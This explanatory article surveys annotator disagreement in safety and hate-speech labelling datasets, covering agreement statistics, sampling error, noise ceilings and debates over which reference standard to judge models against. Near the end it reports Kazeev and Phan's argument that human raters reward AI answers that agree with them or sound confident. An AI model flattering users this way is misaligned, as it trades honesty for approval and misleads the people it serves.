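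They also fitted a separate model to each of five language models acting as annotators. On new texts about drugs and weapons, the fitted models predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of the labels correctly. Some missed many unsafe texts, and the one fitted to a small Qwen model identified only 47 per cent of the texts that Qwen had labelled unsafe. The researchers also edited texts to remove whatever had triggered an unsafe label. The annotator's new label matched the fitted model's prediction for most of the edited texts, although some of the edits did little more than add a note that the text was fictional. These tests all used language models as annotators, so they don't show how well a fitted model describes an individual person.

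The human ratings came from DICES, in which 123 people rated the safety of a chatbot's replies in 350 conversations. Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule to each person's ratings and compared it with a rule fitted to experts' labels. Some raters seemed to have misunderstood the task in the way described earlier, because they marked conversations unsafe based on what the user wrote.

Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. The experts had labelled such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute both disagreements to unclear policy, since the instructions didn't cover these replies, and concede that the raters' objections had some merit.

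They also looked for differences in values by fitting rules to the majority label within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials rated this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, but raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

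Oesterling and colleagues suggest that developers could add the rules specific to under-represented groups to the majority's rule, so that the combined rule would catch content that any group considers harmful. But their rules can only count against a text's safety, so combining them would settle every such dispute, including the one about tea, in favour of whoever objects.

### Where the causes run together

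In the DICES results, unclear policy and differing values overlap as causes of disagreement, as they did with the rule against offensive language. Oesterling and colleagues blamed the policy when individual raters objected to a chatbot changing the subject, but the same objection counted as a difference in values when Millennials raised it about the flat-Earth conversation. If the developers now write that a chatbot must correct false claims, they will make the policy clearer by siding with the Millennials.

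An apparent misunderstanding of the instructions may sometimes be a real difference of judgment. A rater who marks a polite reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have forgotten to rate only the chatbot, or may believe that such a reply is itself unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show which annotators disagree and about what, but not why.

A careless annotator can be as consistent as one who holds a firm view. Suppose an annotator skims each text for the word "gun" and marks it unsafe if the word appears. A rule fitted to those labels would be short and very accurate, and it would be the same as the rule for someone who objects to any mention of firearms. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends giving annotators the same item twice, because people should agree with themselves even on subjects where they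 disagree with one another. The skimmer would pass that test. Planting a text about a glue gun would be a better way to tell the two annotators apart, because only the skimmer would be likely to mark it unsafe.

Changes over time can also reveal carelessness. Annotators who labelled the sentiment of political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, often disagreed about whether a text was negative or neutral. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) treats this as real ambiguity, because it was the main disagreement in every batch and Setswana speakers often criticise indirectly. Agreement fell in the later batches because annotators began to confuse all the labels with one another, which looks much more like inattention. But looking for changes over time would miss an annotator who was careless from the start.

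The biggest gap in the evidence is that VariErr, the language-model work built on it and the measurement framework's only trial all concern language inference. An annotator who took 5 cents to be the highest price can reread the sentence and see the mistake. Rereading is less likely to settle how to label the festival comment. Someone who withdraws the label "hate speech" after seeing a colleague's explanation may have noticed a misreading, or may have been talked out of a sincere opinion, and the label would count as an error under VariErr's definition in both cases.

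*ToxiREX* comes closest to repeating the exercise with toxic language. Three annotators reviewed their disagreements about what 47 English comments implied, such as whom a comment targeted and whether it described that target's behaviour or character. Their original answers were identical for 34 to 82 per cent of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72 per cent of the comments for every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to differences of perspective. However, the researchers had picked only comments on whose toxicity the annotators already agreed, so the results don't show how often mistakes cause disagreements about toxicity itself.

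## Datasets that keep every annotator's label

To tell mistakes from sincere disagreements, researchers need to know who chose which label. Datasets that keep only the majority label leave this out. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) surveys work by researchers who object to reducing annotators' votes to a single label, a position known as perspectivism.

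In 2015, Aroyo and Welty questioned the assumption that each example has one true label. Basile and colleagues presented perspectivism as a framework in 2021 and distinguished two forms. In the weak form, researchers collect labels from as many annotators as they can and publish all of them. In the strong form, they also train and test models on the separate labels, along with any information they have about the annotators. A team that follows only the weak form can still train its own model on majority labels, but others can use the published labels differently. Under the strong form, a model also has to predict minority labels correctly, and critics doubt that every view deserves this.

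### Four datasets

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In the part that Oesterling and colleagues used, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations. The DICES researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. They later dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or rating every conversation the same, which left 104. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States.

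Raters of the 350 conversations answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe, so two raters who both rated a conversation unsafe may have objected to different things. About a third of the ratings were unsafe. In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of them. The experts were usually stricter, calling 30 per cent of all the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and only 4 per cent safe when the majority called them unsafe.

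DIVE applies the same approach to images. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 pairs of a text prompt and the image a model generated from it. They recruited 637 raters from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity and collected 31,980 ratings, about 32 per pair. On a five-point scale, each rater scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Agreement was only 0.24, which is unsurprising because the researchers had deliberately favoured pairs that split earlier judges evenly.

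MD-Agreement contains many more items with far fewer labels each. For *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five Americans judge whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The tweets were from 2020 and concerned Covid-19, the US election or Black Lives Matter. To catch careless work, the researchers made sure every batch of five included a hidden test tweet whose label three linguists had agreed on, and threw out the batch if the annotator got that tweet wrong. The annotators were unanimous on 42 per cent of the tweets, split four to one on 29 per cent and three to two on 28 per cent. They split three to two on "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", with the majority choosing not offensive.

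These percentages don't show how often people disagree about tweets in general. The researchers first ran five classifiers on 400,000 tweets, and all five agreed on about 92 per cent of them. They then filled two thirds of the dataset with tweets on which the classifiers had disagreed.

Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM preference dataset in 2024. To build it, they had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and score the responses. The participants chose what to talk about, so each response normally has a score from only one person. Researchers can use PRISM to study what different people prefer, but it doesn't provide a label distribution for any one response.

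### What annotators' backgrounds explain

Three of the four research teams wanted a varied pool of annotators, while the MD-Agreement team wanted annotators familiar with American politics. Three of the four teams also recorded annotators' backgrounds, partly to find out whether these explain disagreement.

In DIVE, harm scores differ to some extent between demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues estimated a 57 per cent probability that a Black rater would give a picture a higher harm score than a White rater, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was 55 per cent for women compared with men, and 50.3 per cent for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels made up only of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters would probably flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would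 pass. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly links polarised labels in toxicity datasets to annotators' ethnicity and gender, including in the larger part of DICES.

However, background says very little about why two particular people disagree. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each label as the sum of three parts:

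label = average view of the text + shift linked to the annotator's background + personal remainder

They then measured how much of the variation among labels for the same text each background trait explained. The most any trait explained was 1.7 per cent in DICES, 2.6 per cent in POPQUORN (a set of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness) and 6.2 per cent in D3CODE (which has annotators from many countries). Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups. Several traits together could explain more. DIVE offers some evidence of this, because young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than young raters in general.

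In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) found no annotator trait with a reliable effect of its own in POPQUORN or in the hate speech ratings collected by Kennedy and colleagues. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't account for some individuals being stricter than others. Without that adjustment, fifty harsh ratings from one strict woman are treated as fifty pieces of evidence about women. Annotators' backgrounds did matter in combination with the text. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'.

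*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 per cent of the variation in a set of sexism labels to the tweets, leaving 8 per cent for demographics and everything else. Most of that 92 per cent isn't disagreement between annotators, since it includes the difference between tweets that nearly everyone finds sexist and tweets that hardly anyone does.

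Group membership can have a small effect on individual labels and a large effect on a panel's average, because averaging cancels out personal quirks but not a tendency that a whole group shares. Wang and colleagues saw this when they gave language models the annotators' backgrounds. With the best prompting method, the models' accuracy on individual labels rose only from 58.7 to 58.8 per cent, but their average squared error in predicting the share of all annotators who found a text offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that gain came from the models predicting somewhat less consensus.

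### What an agreement score measures

Rastogi and colleagues cite the work of Klaus Krippendorff for their agreement figure. Krippendorff's alpha is a standard coefficient of this kind:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The labels that Ana, Ben and Carla gave the five festival comments show how it works. All three agreed on comments 2 and 4. On each of the other three comments, one person differed from the other two, so two of the three possible pairs of annotators disagreed. The observed disagreement is the average over the five comments:

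(2/3 + 0 + 2/3 + 0 + 2/3) / 5 = 0.40

The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 15 (7 yes and 8 no) differ, which is 56/105, or 0.53. The observed disagreement is 0.40, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.53 = 0.25, almost the same as in DIVE.

Alpha is calculated from the votes, and neither shows why people disagree. If Carla had shared Ben's view of hate speech but misread comments 1 and 5, alpha would still be 0.25.

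Alpha also depends on which items the researchers chose. If they added five comments about the festival's opening hours, and all three annotators labelled them not hateful, alpha would rise to 0.46 even though the labels on the original comments hadn't changed. So a low alpha from a dataset chosen for its hard cases, such as DIVE, is not comparable with a higher one from a random sample.

### How many annotators are enough

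Suppose that a share p of some population would call a comment hateful, and that n people drawn at random from it label the comment. The share of them who choose "hateful" will typically miss p by about one standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The error is largest when opinion is evenly divided, at p = 0.5. The table gives it for several datasets, including ChaosNLI, a language inference dataset with 100 labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs.

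| Dataset | Labels per item | Standard error at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.29 |
| MD-Agreement | 5 | 0.22 |
| POPQUORN | about 9 | 0.17 |
| DIVE, D3CODE | about 32 | 0.09 |
| DICES, 990 conversations | 60–70 | 0.06 |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.05 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123 | 0.045 |

With three annotators, the vote on a single comment is very weak evidence of how the population would divide. A comment that splits the population in half has a 25 per cent chance of a unanimous vote from three annotators and about a 6 per cent chance from five. Even 123 annotators can't reliably distinguish a comment that half the population finds hateful from one that 60 per cent find hateful. To make that gap two standard errors wide, researchers would need nearly 200 separate annotators for each comment.

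Claims about a whole dataset need far fewer labels per item than claims about a single item, because the errors on different items largely cancel out. Three votes per post are enough to estimate how often two annotators disagree across HateXplain, but too few to tell how contested any given post is.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports training models on ChaosNLI with soft labels made from between 3 and 100 annotators per sentence pair. Ten annotators were enough for 87 to 95 per cent of the possible improvement over majority-label training in how closely the models' predicted label proportions matched people's. The models needed 20 to 50 annotators to learn which pairs divided people most. Kohli explains that the first measure depends mainly on the share of the most popular label, which a few annotators estimate fairly well,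 whereas the second also depends on the smaller shares.

Kohli also tried adding the same amount of doubt to every majority label, as a free substitute for all these annotators. The resulting models' uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at 0.49 at most, about the same as with plain majority labels. Soft labels from 100 annotators raised the correlation to 0.64. So the models learned something from the real votes about which pairs are ambiguous, though the numbers may well differ for toxicity.

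Researchers who want to make claims about individual items can use ChaosNLI or DICES. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) used ChaosNLI to test whether words such as "not" and "most" make a sentence pair more divisive. These words explained only a few per cent of the differences in disagreement between pairs. Had each pair had only three labels, noisy votes could easily have caused a result that small. Of the two datasets, only DICES concerns a contested category. DIVE and D3CODE can separate an item that splits people evenly from one that nearly everyone accepts, but they can't support much finer distinctions.

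The standard error also accounts only for random sampling variation. The raters in DICES were recruited to balance age and ethnicity rather than to match the US population, and recruiting more raters the same way wouldn't correct that mismatch.

### The best score a model could reach

If the labels are noisy, even a perfect model will seem to make mistakes. Say a model predicts that a share q of people will call a comment hateful, and researchers compare this with the votes of n annotators. On average,

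squared error = (q − p)² + p(1 − p) / n

A better model can shrink the first term to zero. The second term is the square of the standard error, and no model can reduce it without knowing something about the particular annotators. At p = 0.5, the second term is 0.083 with three annotators and 0.002 with 123. The noise ceiling is the score a model would get if only the second term were left.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) works out a ceiling for a model that predicts how safe people think a street looks in a photograph. A single person's rating had a reliability of only 0.138. Each photograph had 7.4 ratings on average, and the average of k ratings has a reliability of

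k × 0.138 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.138)

which is 0.54 for 7.4 ratings. The highest correlation that any model could reach is the square root of this, about 0.74. The model's actual correlation of 0.26 was therefore 35 per cent of what was possible. With 123 ratings per photograph, the ceiling would have been 0.98.

Annotator disagreement limits how well any model can score, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model is confused. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports that classifiers scored about 0.91 on the unanimous tweets in MD-Agreement and 0.62 on those with a three-to-two split. If 60 per cent of people find a tweet offensive, five annotators will produce an "offensive" majority only 68 per cent of the time. A model that estimated the share correctly and labelled the tweet offensive would therefore disagree with the majority label in almost a third of cases.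 The classifier scores and this agreement rate aren't on the same scale, but much of the drop could come from unstable labels rather than model confusion.

The datasets that most need a ceiling on model accuracy have too few labels per text to estimate it. If opinion on a text is evenly divided, no model can predict a random person's label more than half the time. With three annotators, though, the larger side of the vote is always two thirds or all of them, and averages 75 per cent, so a ceiling estimated directly from the votes will be much too high.

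In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimates what share of a classifier's errors are unavoidable on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. The estimates ranged from 38 to 103 per cent, depending on the method used to correct for the small number of labels. (A figure above 100 would mean that the classifier had beaten the best possible model.) The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable. Some of the disagreement between annotators also comes from mistakes, and counting those as real ambiguity makes a model look closer to its limit than it is.

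A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 80 per cent of people would call a text offensive, two random people agree about it 68 per cent of the time, while a model that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 80 per cent of the time.

### Predicting people and predicting votes

Learning With Disagreements is a competition for models trained with a strong perspectivist approach. Its 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, included the MD-Agreement dataset. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and the natural language inference labels from VariErr. The 2025 edition therefore offers only indirect evidence about categories such as toxic.

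In Task A, systems predicted the label distribution for each item. In Task B, they predicted which label each annotator had chosen. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

The organisers scored Task A by distance, so lower is better. For irony and inference, they added up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. If a system predicts that 80 per cent of annotators will find a reply ironic and 60 per cent do, the distance is 0.4, made up of 0.2 for "ironic" and 0.2 for "not ironic". Sarcasm and paraphrase had graded scales, so the distance also depended on how many steps the votes were misplaced by. In Task B, the score was the share of labels a system got wrong or, on the graded scales, the size of its error as a fraction of the scale. The baseline in the table always gave the most common answer.

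| Data | Annotators in total | Task A, best (baseline) | Task B, best (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.746 (1.170) | 0.156 (0.239) |
| Irony | 506 | 0.422 (0.518) | 0.289 (0.316) |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.983 (3.231) | 0.080 (0.362) |
| Inference | 4 | 0.233 (0.595) | 0.124 (0.345) |

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. Its makers trained a language model further on the competition data, then showed it as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. On irony it predicted 71 per cent of individual labels correctly, against 68 per cent for the baseline, and no other system beat the baseline by a significant margin. Systems did far better on paraphrase and inference, where the same four people had labelled everything. But the leading systems also used those annotators' written explanations, so the comparison with irony isn't fair.

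The noise ceiling may explain much of why the irony scores for Task A look poor. Each reply had about five labels. If 30 per cent of people would find a reply ironic, a system that predicted exactly 30 per cent would still be an average distance of 0.35 from the votes of five random annotators. The winning score of 0.422 may therefore be fairly close to the limit for a system with no information about the five annotators, although one that used data on their labelling habits could do better.

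The three leading systems used those habits, predicting each annotator's label first and then adding the labels up to get a distribution. In Opt-ICL, an annotator's earlier labels helped a great deal and demographic information hardly at all, which fits what Wang and colleagues found about individuals. Another team got some benefit from nationality and ethnicity with a smaller model. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show whether any system could predict the labels of someone new.

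*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 language models on something closer to that. Given only a description of a group of people, the models had to predict how that group had answered questions from 20 datasets, including ChaosNLI. A score of 0 meant doing no better than guessing that every answer was equally popular, and 100 meant a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. Much stronger models have come out since.

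*Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) compared models on judging how two pieces of text are connected, for example as cause and effect. Models trained on label distributions were best at predicting those distributions, but models trained on individual annotators' labels were best at predicting which label each annotator would choose.

A model can also match the annotators' proportions fairly well overall without identifying which items divide them. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which covers Arabic comments labelled for sexism, training on soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also marked comments as contested more often than the annotators disagreed. The models were only 0.01 to 0.08 better than a simple word-count method at ranking contested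 comments above unanimous ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

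## What a model should be judged against

The festival comment received five votes for hate speech, four for offensive and one for neither, and the model gave the three labels probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 per cent. Whether that output is an error depends on the reference standard. The main candidates are the majority label, the whole label distribution, the judgment of the people the comment targets, and a written policy that experts apply.

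For the last two, suppose that three of the ten annotators belong to the immigrant community that holds the festival, and that all three chose hate speech. Suppose too that the news site's written policy counts a comment as hate speech only if it mentions a characteristic such as nationality or religion. This comment mentions only "these people", so the site's trained moderators label it offensive.

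The distance in the table adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and those each standard requires, as in the 2025 competition. It ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for the worst possible output.

| Standard | Correct answer | Model's top answer (hate speech) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | hate speech | right | 1.0 |
| Label distribution | 50 / 40 / 10 | no single right answer | 0 |
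| Annotators from the community | hate speech | right | 1.0 |
| Written policy | offensive | wrong | 1.2 |

Retraining can't improve the model on every row. If the model learned to give the three labels 95, 4 and 1 per cent, its distances from the majority label and from the community's judgment would both fall to 0.1, but its distance from the label distribution would rise to 0.9 and its distance from the policy to 1.92.

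Whether the model is confused also depends on the standard. The policy sharply distinguishes hate speech from offensive language, so by that standard a model that gives them similar probabilities has failed to separate them. The same model is exactly right about this comment if it is judged against the label distribution.

The standards can differ considerably in real data. In DICES, a model that matched the majority label every time would be wrong about a third of the time by the experts' standard. Developers should therefore choose a standard before they look at the results, because afterwards they can often find one that the model passes.

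### Asking for opinions or enforcing a rule

The standard a dataset can support depends partly on what its makers asked the annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own views, as in an opinion survey, while in prescriptive labelling they apply one view that the dataset's makers have set out in guidelines. Someone studying what people believe about hate speech needs descriptive labels, and a company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

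The meaning of disagreement depends on whether annotators are applying a shared rule or giving their own opinions. If two annotators applying the same rule disagree, either one of them has misapplied it or the rule doesn't settle the case. The dataset's makers can then correct the label or extend the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, which surveys opinion, disagreement may reflect a real difference of opinion or a slip, and there is no correct answer to check it against. An agreement score then shows at best how much opinion varies, not how good the data are. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes agreement of 0.27 in GoEmotions as low and 0.46 in HateXplain as moderate. These scores would be disappointing if the annotators were enforcing a rule, but they would not be a defect in a survey of opinion.

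Röttger and colleagues demonstrated the difference by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and having everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The first group was asked, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

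Agreement was 0.20 among the people who gave their own opinion, 0.15 among those with the short definition and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. Those with only the definition also tended to disagree about the same tweets as those giving their opinion, so they were probably giving their own opinions too.

The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can get people to apply the same rule, but not that the rule is good. Annotators might agree just as well if detailed guidelines defined hate speech badly. It would also help to know which part of the guidelines led to each label, but most projects don't record this. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators note the relevant guidelines for every item. A critic of the news site's moderators could then see that they chose their label because nationality or religion wasn't mentioned, and dispute that rule.

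### The case for copying the distribution

The argument for copying the whole distribution is that a question can have several valid answers, and a single label keeps only one. Plank cites research on language inference that found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of the data. Plank also cites Alm's (2011) suggestion that where there is no real ground truth, it may be more useful to ask whether an answer is acceptable than whether it is right. Röttger and colleagues suggest that comparing a model's prediction with the label distribution can help estimate how acceptable users would find it. If the model calls the festival comment hate speech, half of the ten annotators would agree, but the majority label does not show that the other half would disagree.

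A distribution can also show which cases are contested. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of people in eight countries (Jiang et al., 2021). Participants differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but in every country they saw support for mass murder as very harmful. A platform could let a model handle the clear cases and send the contested ones to a human moderator.

Plank complains that even researchers who train models on human label variation mostly test them against a single correct label, the standard they set out to replace.

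The distribution has weaknesses as a standard, though, because it depends on who did the labelling. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that older adults can have distinctive views on ageing, and that majority votes hide these views because crowdworkers are mostly younger. A model that copied the whole distribution would keep the few older annotators' votes but still under-represent older people.

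A distribution of votes also doesn't determine what to do. The news site must either remove the festival comment or leave it up. It could remove any comment that at least 40 per cent of people find hateful, or set the limit at 60 per cent, but the votes don't show which limit is better.

### Whether hate is a matter of opinion

In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) object to treating every annotator's view of sexism or racism as equally valid. They think that approach can suit sentiment analysis but not hate speech, and they accuse researchers of confusing hate with offence. Abercrombie also co-wrote the survey of perspectivist research.

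They argue that offence is a personal experience. An American is more likely than a European to take offence when someone burns the American flag, and only the individual knows how much offence they feel. Sexism and racism depend on a culture, because they rest on shared stereotypes. Researchers can catalogue a society's stereotypes about women and then determine whether a sentence contains one, though the answer may change as the society does. In this account, a statement is hate speech if it contains such a stereotype, whether or not it offends anyone. The claim that women need to be protected would count, although many annotators might think it harmless or even kind.

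Cercas Curry and colleagues give several possible reasons why annotators disagree. The labels may really measure offence. Annotators may also lack the experience to recognise a prejudice, and they cite a study in which White annotators were far worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. Others may avoid calling a statement sexist because they agree with it and don't want to be called sexist.

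If they are right, the festival comment is probably hate speech, because it draws on a familiar stereotype of immigrants as noisy and dirty. The four annotators who chose "offensive" would have either missed the stereotype or reported how the comment made them feel. The model's 40 per cent for "offensive" would then accurately reproduce their mistake.

Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately and recruiting annotators with experience of the relevant prejudice. Where that isn't possible, they suggest letting annotators say that they lack the experience to judge an item. They also treat moderation as a separate question, since a slur may be out of place in a public debate but acceptable in research on slurs.

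A perspectivist could reply that the theory settles fewer cases than it seems to. A catalogue may list "immigrants are dirty" as a stereotype, but someone still has to decide whether a complaint about rubbish after a street festival invokes it. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that whoever chooses the definition may ignore minority views. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede much of this. They call the boundaries of these concepts fuzzy, expect communities to keep negotiating them, and admit that a complete classification scheme may be impossible to apply.

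A team can also keep every label without giving each one equal weight. Cercas Curry and colleagues want the judgment of a minority with relevant experience to count for more than that of a majority without it. To follow that advice, a team needs to know who chose which label. This is a good reason to build perspectivist datasets, but a weaker reason to build models that reproduce the votes in proportion.

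### One disputed concept or several

Gallie's work on essentially contested concepts helps clarify what the annotators disagree about. He expected people to weigh the parts of such a concept differently and to keep revising it. He also required that all sides trace their use of the concept back to a shared exemplar, which for democracy was a long tradition of demands and revolts against inequality, and that the competition between them plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

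Gallie uses the exemplar to answer the objection that the parties may be talking about different things. If they all appeal to the same exemplar, they are probably arguing about the same concept. But hate speech isn't an achievement that anyone wants to develop, so his last condition hardly applies.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1972) described a version that doesn't need an achievement. He imagined people who agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test controversial cases against them. They share a concept of unfairness but may have different conceptions of it, meaning different theories of what makes the standard cases unfair. In the same way, annotators who disagree about the festival comment could share a concept of hate speech if they agree that a call to deport every member of a religion is hateful.

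Labels alone can't show whether a sense difference, like the one between Ana and Carla, is a dispute about one concept or a misunderstanding between people who have two, because people who weigh the parts of a single concept differently will also rank comments differently. It would be more revealing to see whether Ana and Carla still disagree after explaining what they mean. If Ana explains that by "hateful" she means prejudice against a group, Carla might answer that she only meant abusive language, and they would have nothing left to argue about. Or Carla might insist that abusive language is what makes a comment hateful, in which case they do disagree.

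If the annotators are disputing one concept, a majority label misrepresents their opinions, while a model that reproduces the distribution of their labels describes those opinions accurately. But the model's output does not match any side's position. Each side thinks its own use of the concept is correct, and none of the ten annotators called the comment 50 per cent hate speech. The description will also go out of date, because the concept is open to revision.

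If annotators understand a word in two different ways, the distribution of their labels mixes answers to two questions. The proportions depend partly on how many people understood the word each way, so there is little reason for a model to copy them. It would be better to ask annotators both questions, as Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend for hate and offence.

Gallie worried that people who realise a concept is essentially contested may stop trying to persuade their opponents and try to silence them instead. A written policy also settles a dispute without persuading everyone, but Röttger and colleagues point out that clear guidelines make the chosen view visible, so people can challenge it.

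### When the majority outvotes the people concerned

Suppose the group a comment attacks makes up a tenth of all annotators, and five randomly chosen annotators rate each comment. There is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five belongs to the group, and less than a 1 per cent chance that three or more do. The group will almost never control the majority label, and will often have no influence on the distribution of labels.

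Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a targeted group are typically well placed to judge whether a statement harms the group, because it affects them most and they are likely to have the most relevant experience. But a dataset may contain few ratings from group members, so the researchers tried to predict how those members would rate a statement.

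One part of their system predicts which groups a text targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular person will find the text, on a scale from 0 to 4, from a description of that person's background and of their experiences and opinions of online content. When the researchers checked the first part by hand on 100 texts, it named exactly the right groups for 58 of them. The whole system predicted the average rating from members of the targeted group with a mean error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a model that had no information about the annotators.

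Single facts about annotators did little to improve the model's predictions. Across the whole dataset, the mean error in predicting individual ratings was 0.88 from the text alone, and adding the annotator's race left it unchanged. Adding all the background and survey answers together reduced it to 0.69. This fits the evidence that no single background trait explains much of why two people disagree.

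Fleisig and colleagues measure how well they can predict these ratings, but not how often the majority outvotes a targeted group, so the size of the problem remains unclear. They warn that predictions should not replace recruiting members of the group, and that members of a group don't all share one opinion. If one of the three annotators from the immigrant community had chosen "offensive", the site would again have to choose between the majority label and the distribution of labels, this time among those three. Fleisig and colleagues suggest taking particular care with texts that divide a targeted group. They also expect difficulty with comments that set two groups against each other, such as a claim that members of one group hurt another.

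### Limits that votes can't change

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) reject aggregated human preferences as the target for AI. They are responding to research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to fit AI to the variety of values people hold. One branch of that research tries to match a model's outputs to the distribution of people's preferences, much like reproducing a label distribution.

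Kazeev and Phan's main complaint is that people often reward an AI for behaviour they say they don't want. People claim to value accuracy and honesty, but tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Raters who lack the expertise to judge an answer may also reward it for sounding fluent and confident. Kazeev and Phan therefore propose a minimum standard that preferences can't override, which is that a model should aim at competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, they accept a wide range of values.

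They want to check each part of the floor against something other than people's approval, such as forecasting scores for accuracy. This would help with some of the disputes in DICES. The floor would favour the Millennials who objected when a chatbot failed to correct a claim that the Earth is flat. Resolving the disagreement over tea for a cough would depend largely on whether tea is sound advice.

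The floor helps much less with the dispute over the festival comment. No forecast or fact-check can establish whether the comment is hateful or merely offensive. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that a model shouldn't undermine the predictable application of rules, which doesn't define hate speech either. The dispute seems to fall within the range of values they accept. Cercas Curry and colleagues would probably disagree, because they think a society's shared stereotypes provide a standard outside individual opinion.

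Kazeev and Phan want a model's stated confidence to match its internal probabilities. An honest model that gives the label "hate speech" a probability of 50 per cent therefore shouldn't present it as certain.

Even setting the floor requires some judgment. Kazeev and Phan would let a model write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial, and they admit that their choice of how strictly to enforce honesty is a practical compromise. They also consider the objection that the floor reflects a particular culture.

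### A written standard that leaves room for judgment

A company can also write a standard that deliberately doesn't settle every case. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. The new version groups the guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

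*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. One is following instructions only literally, which fails in cases that nobody fully anticipated. The other is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Model Spec.

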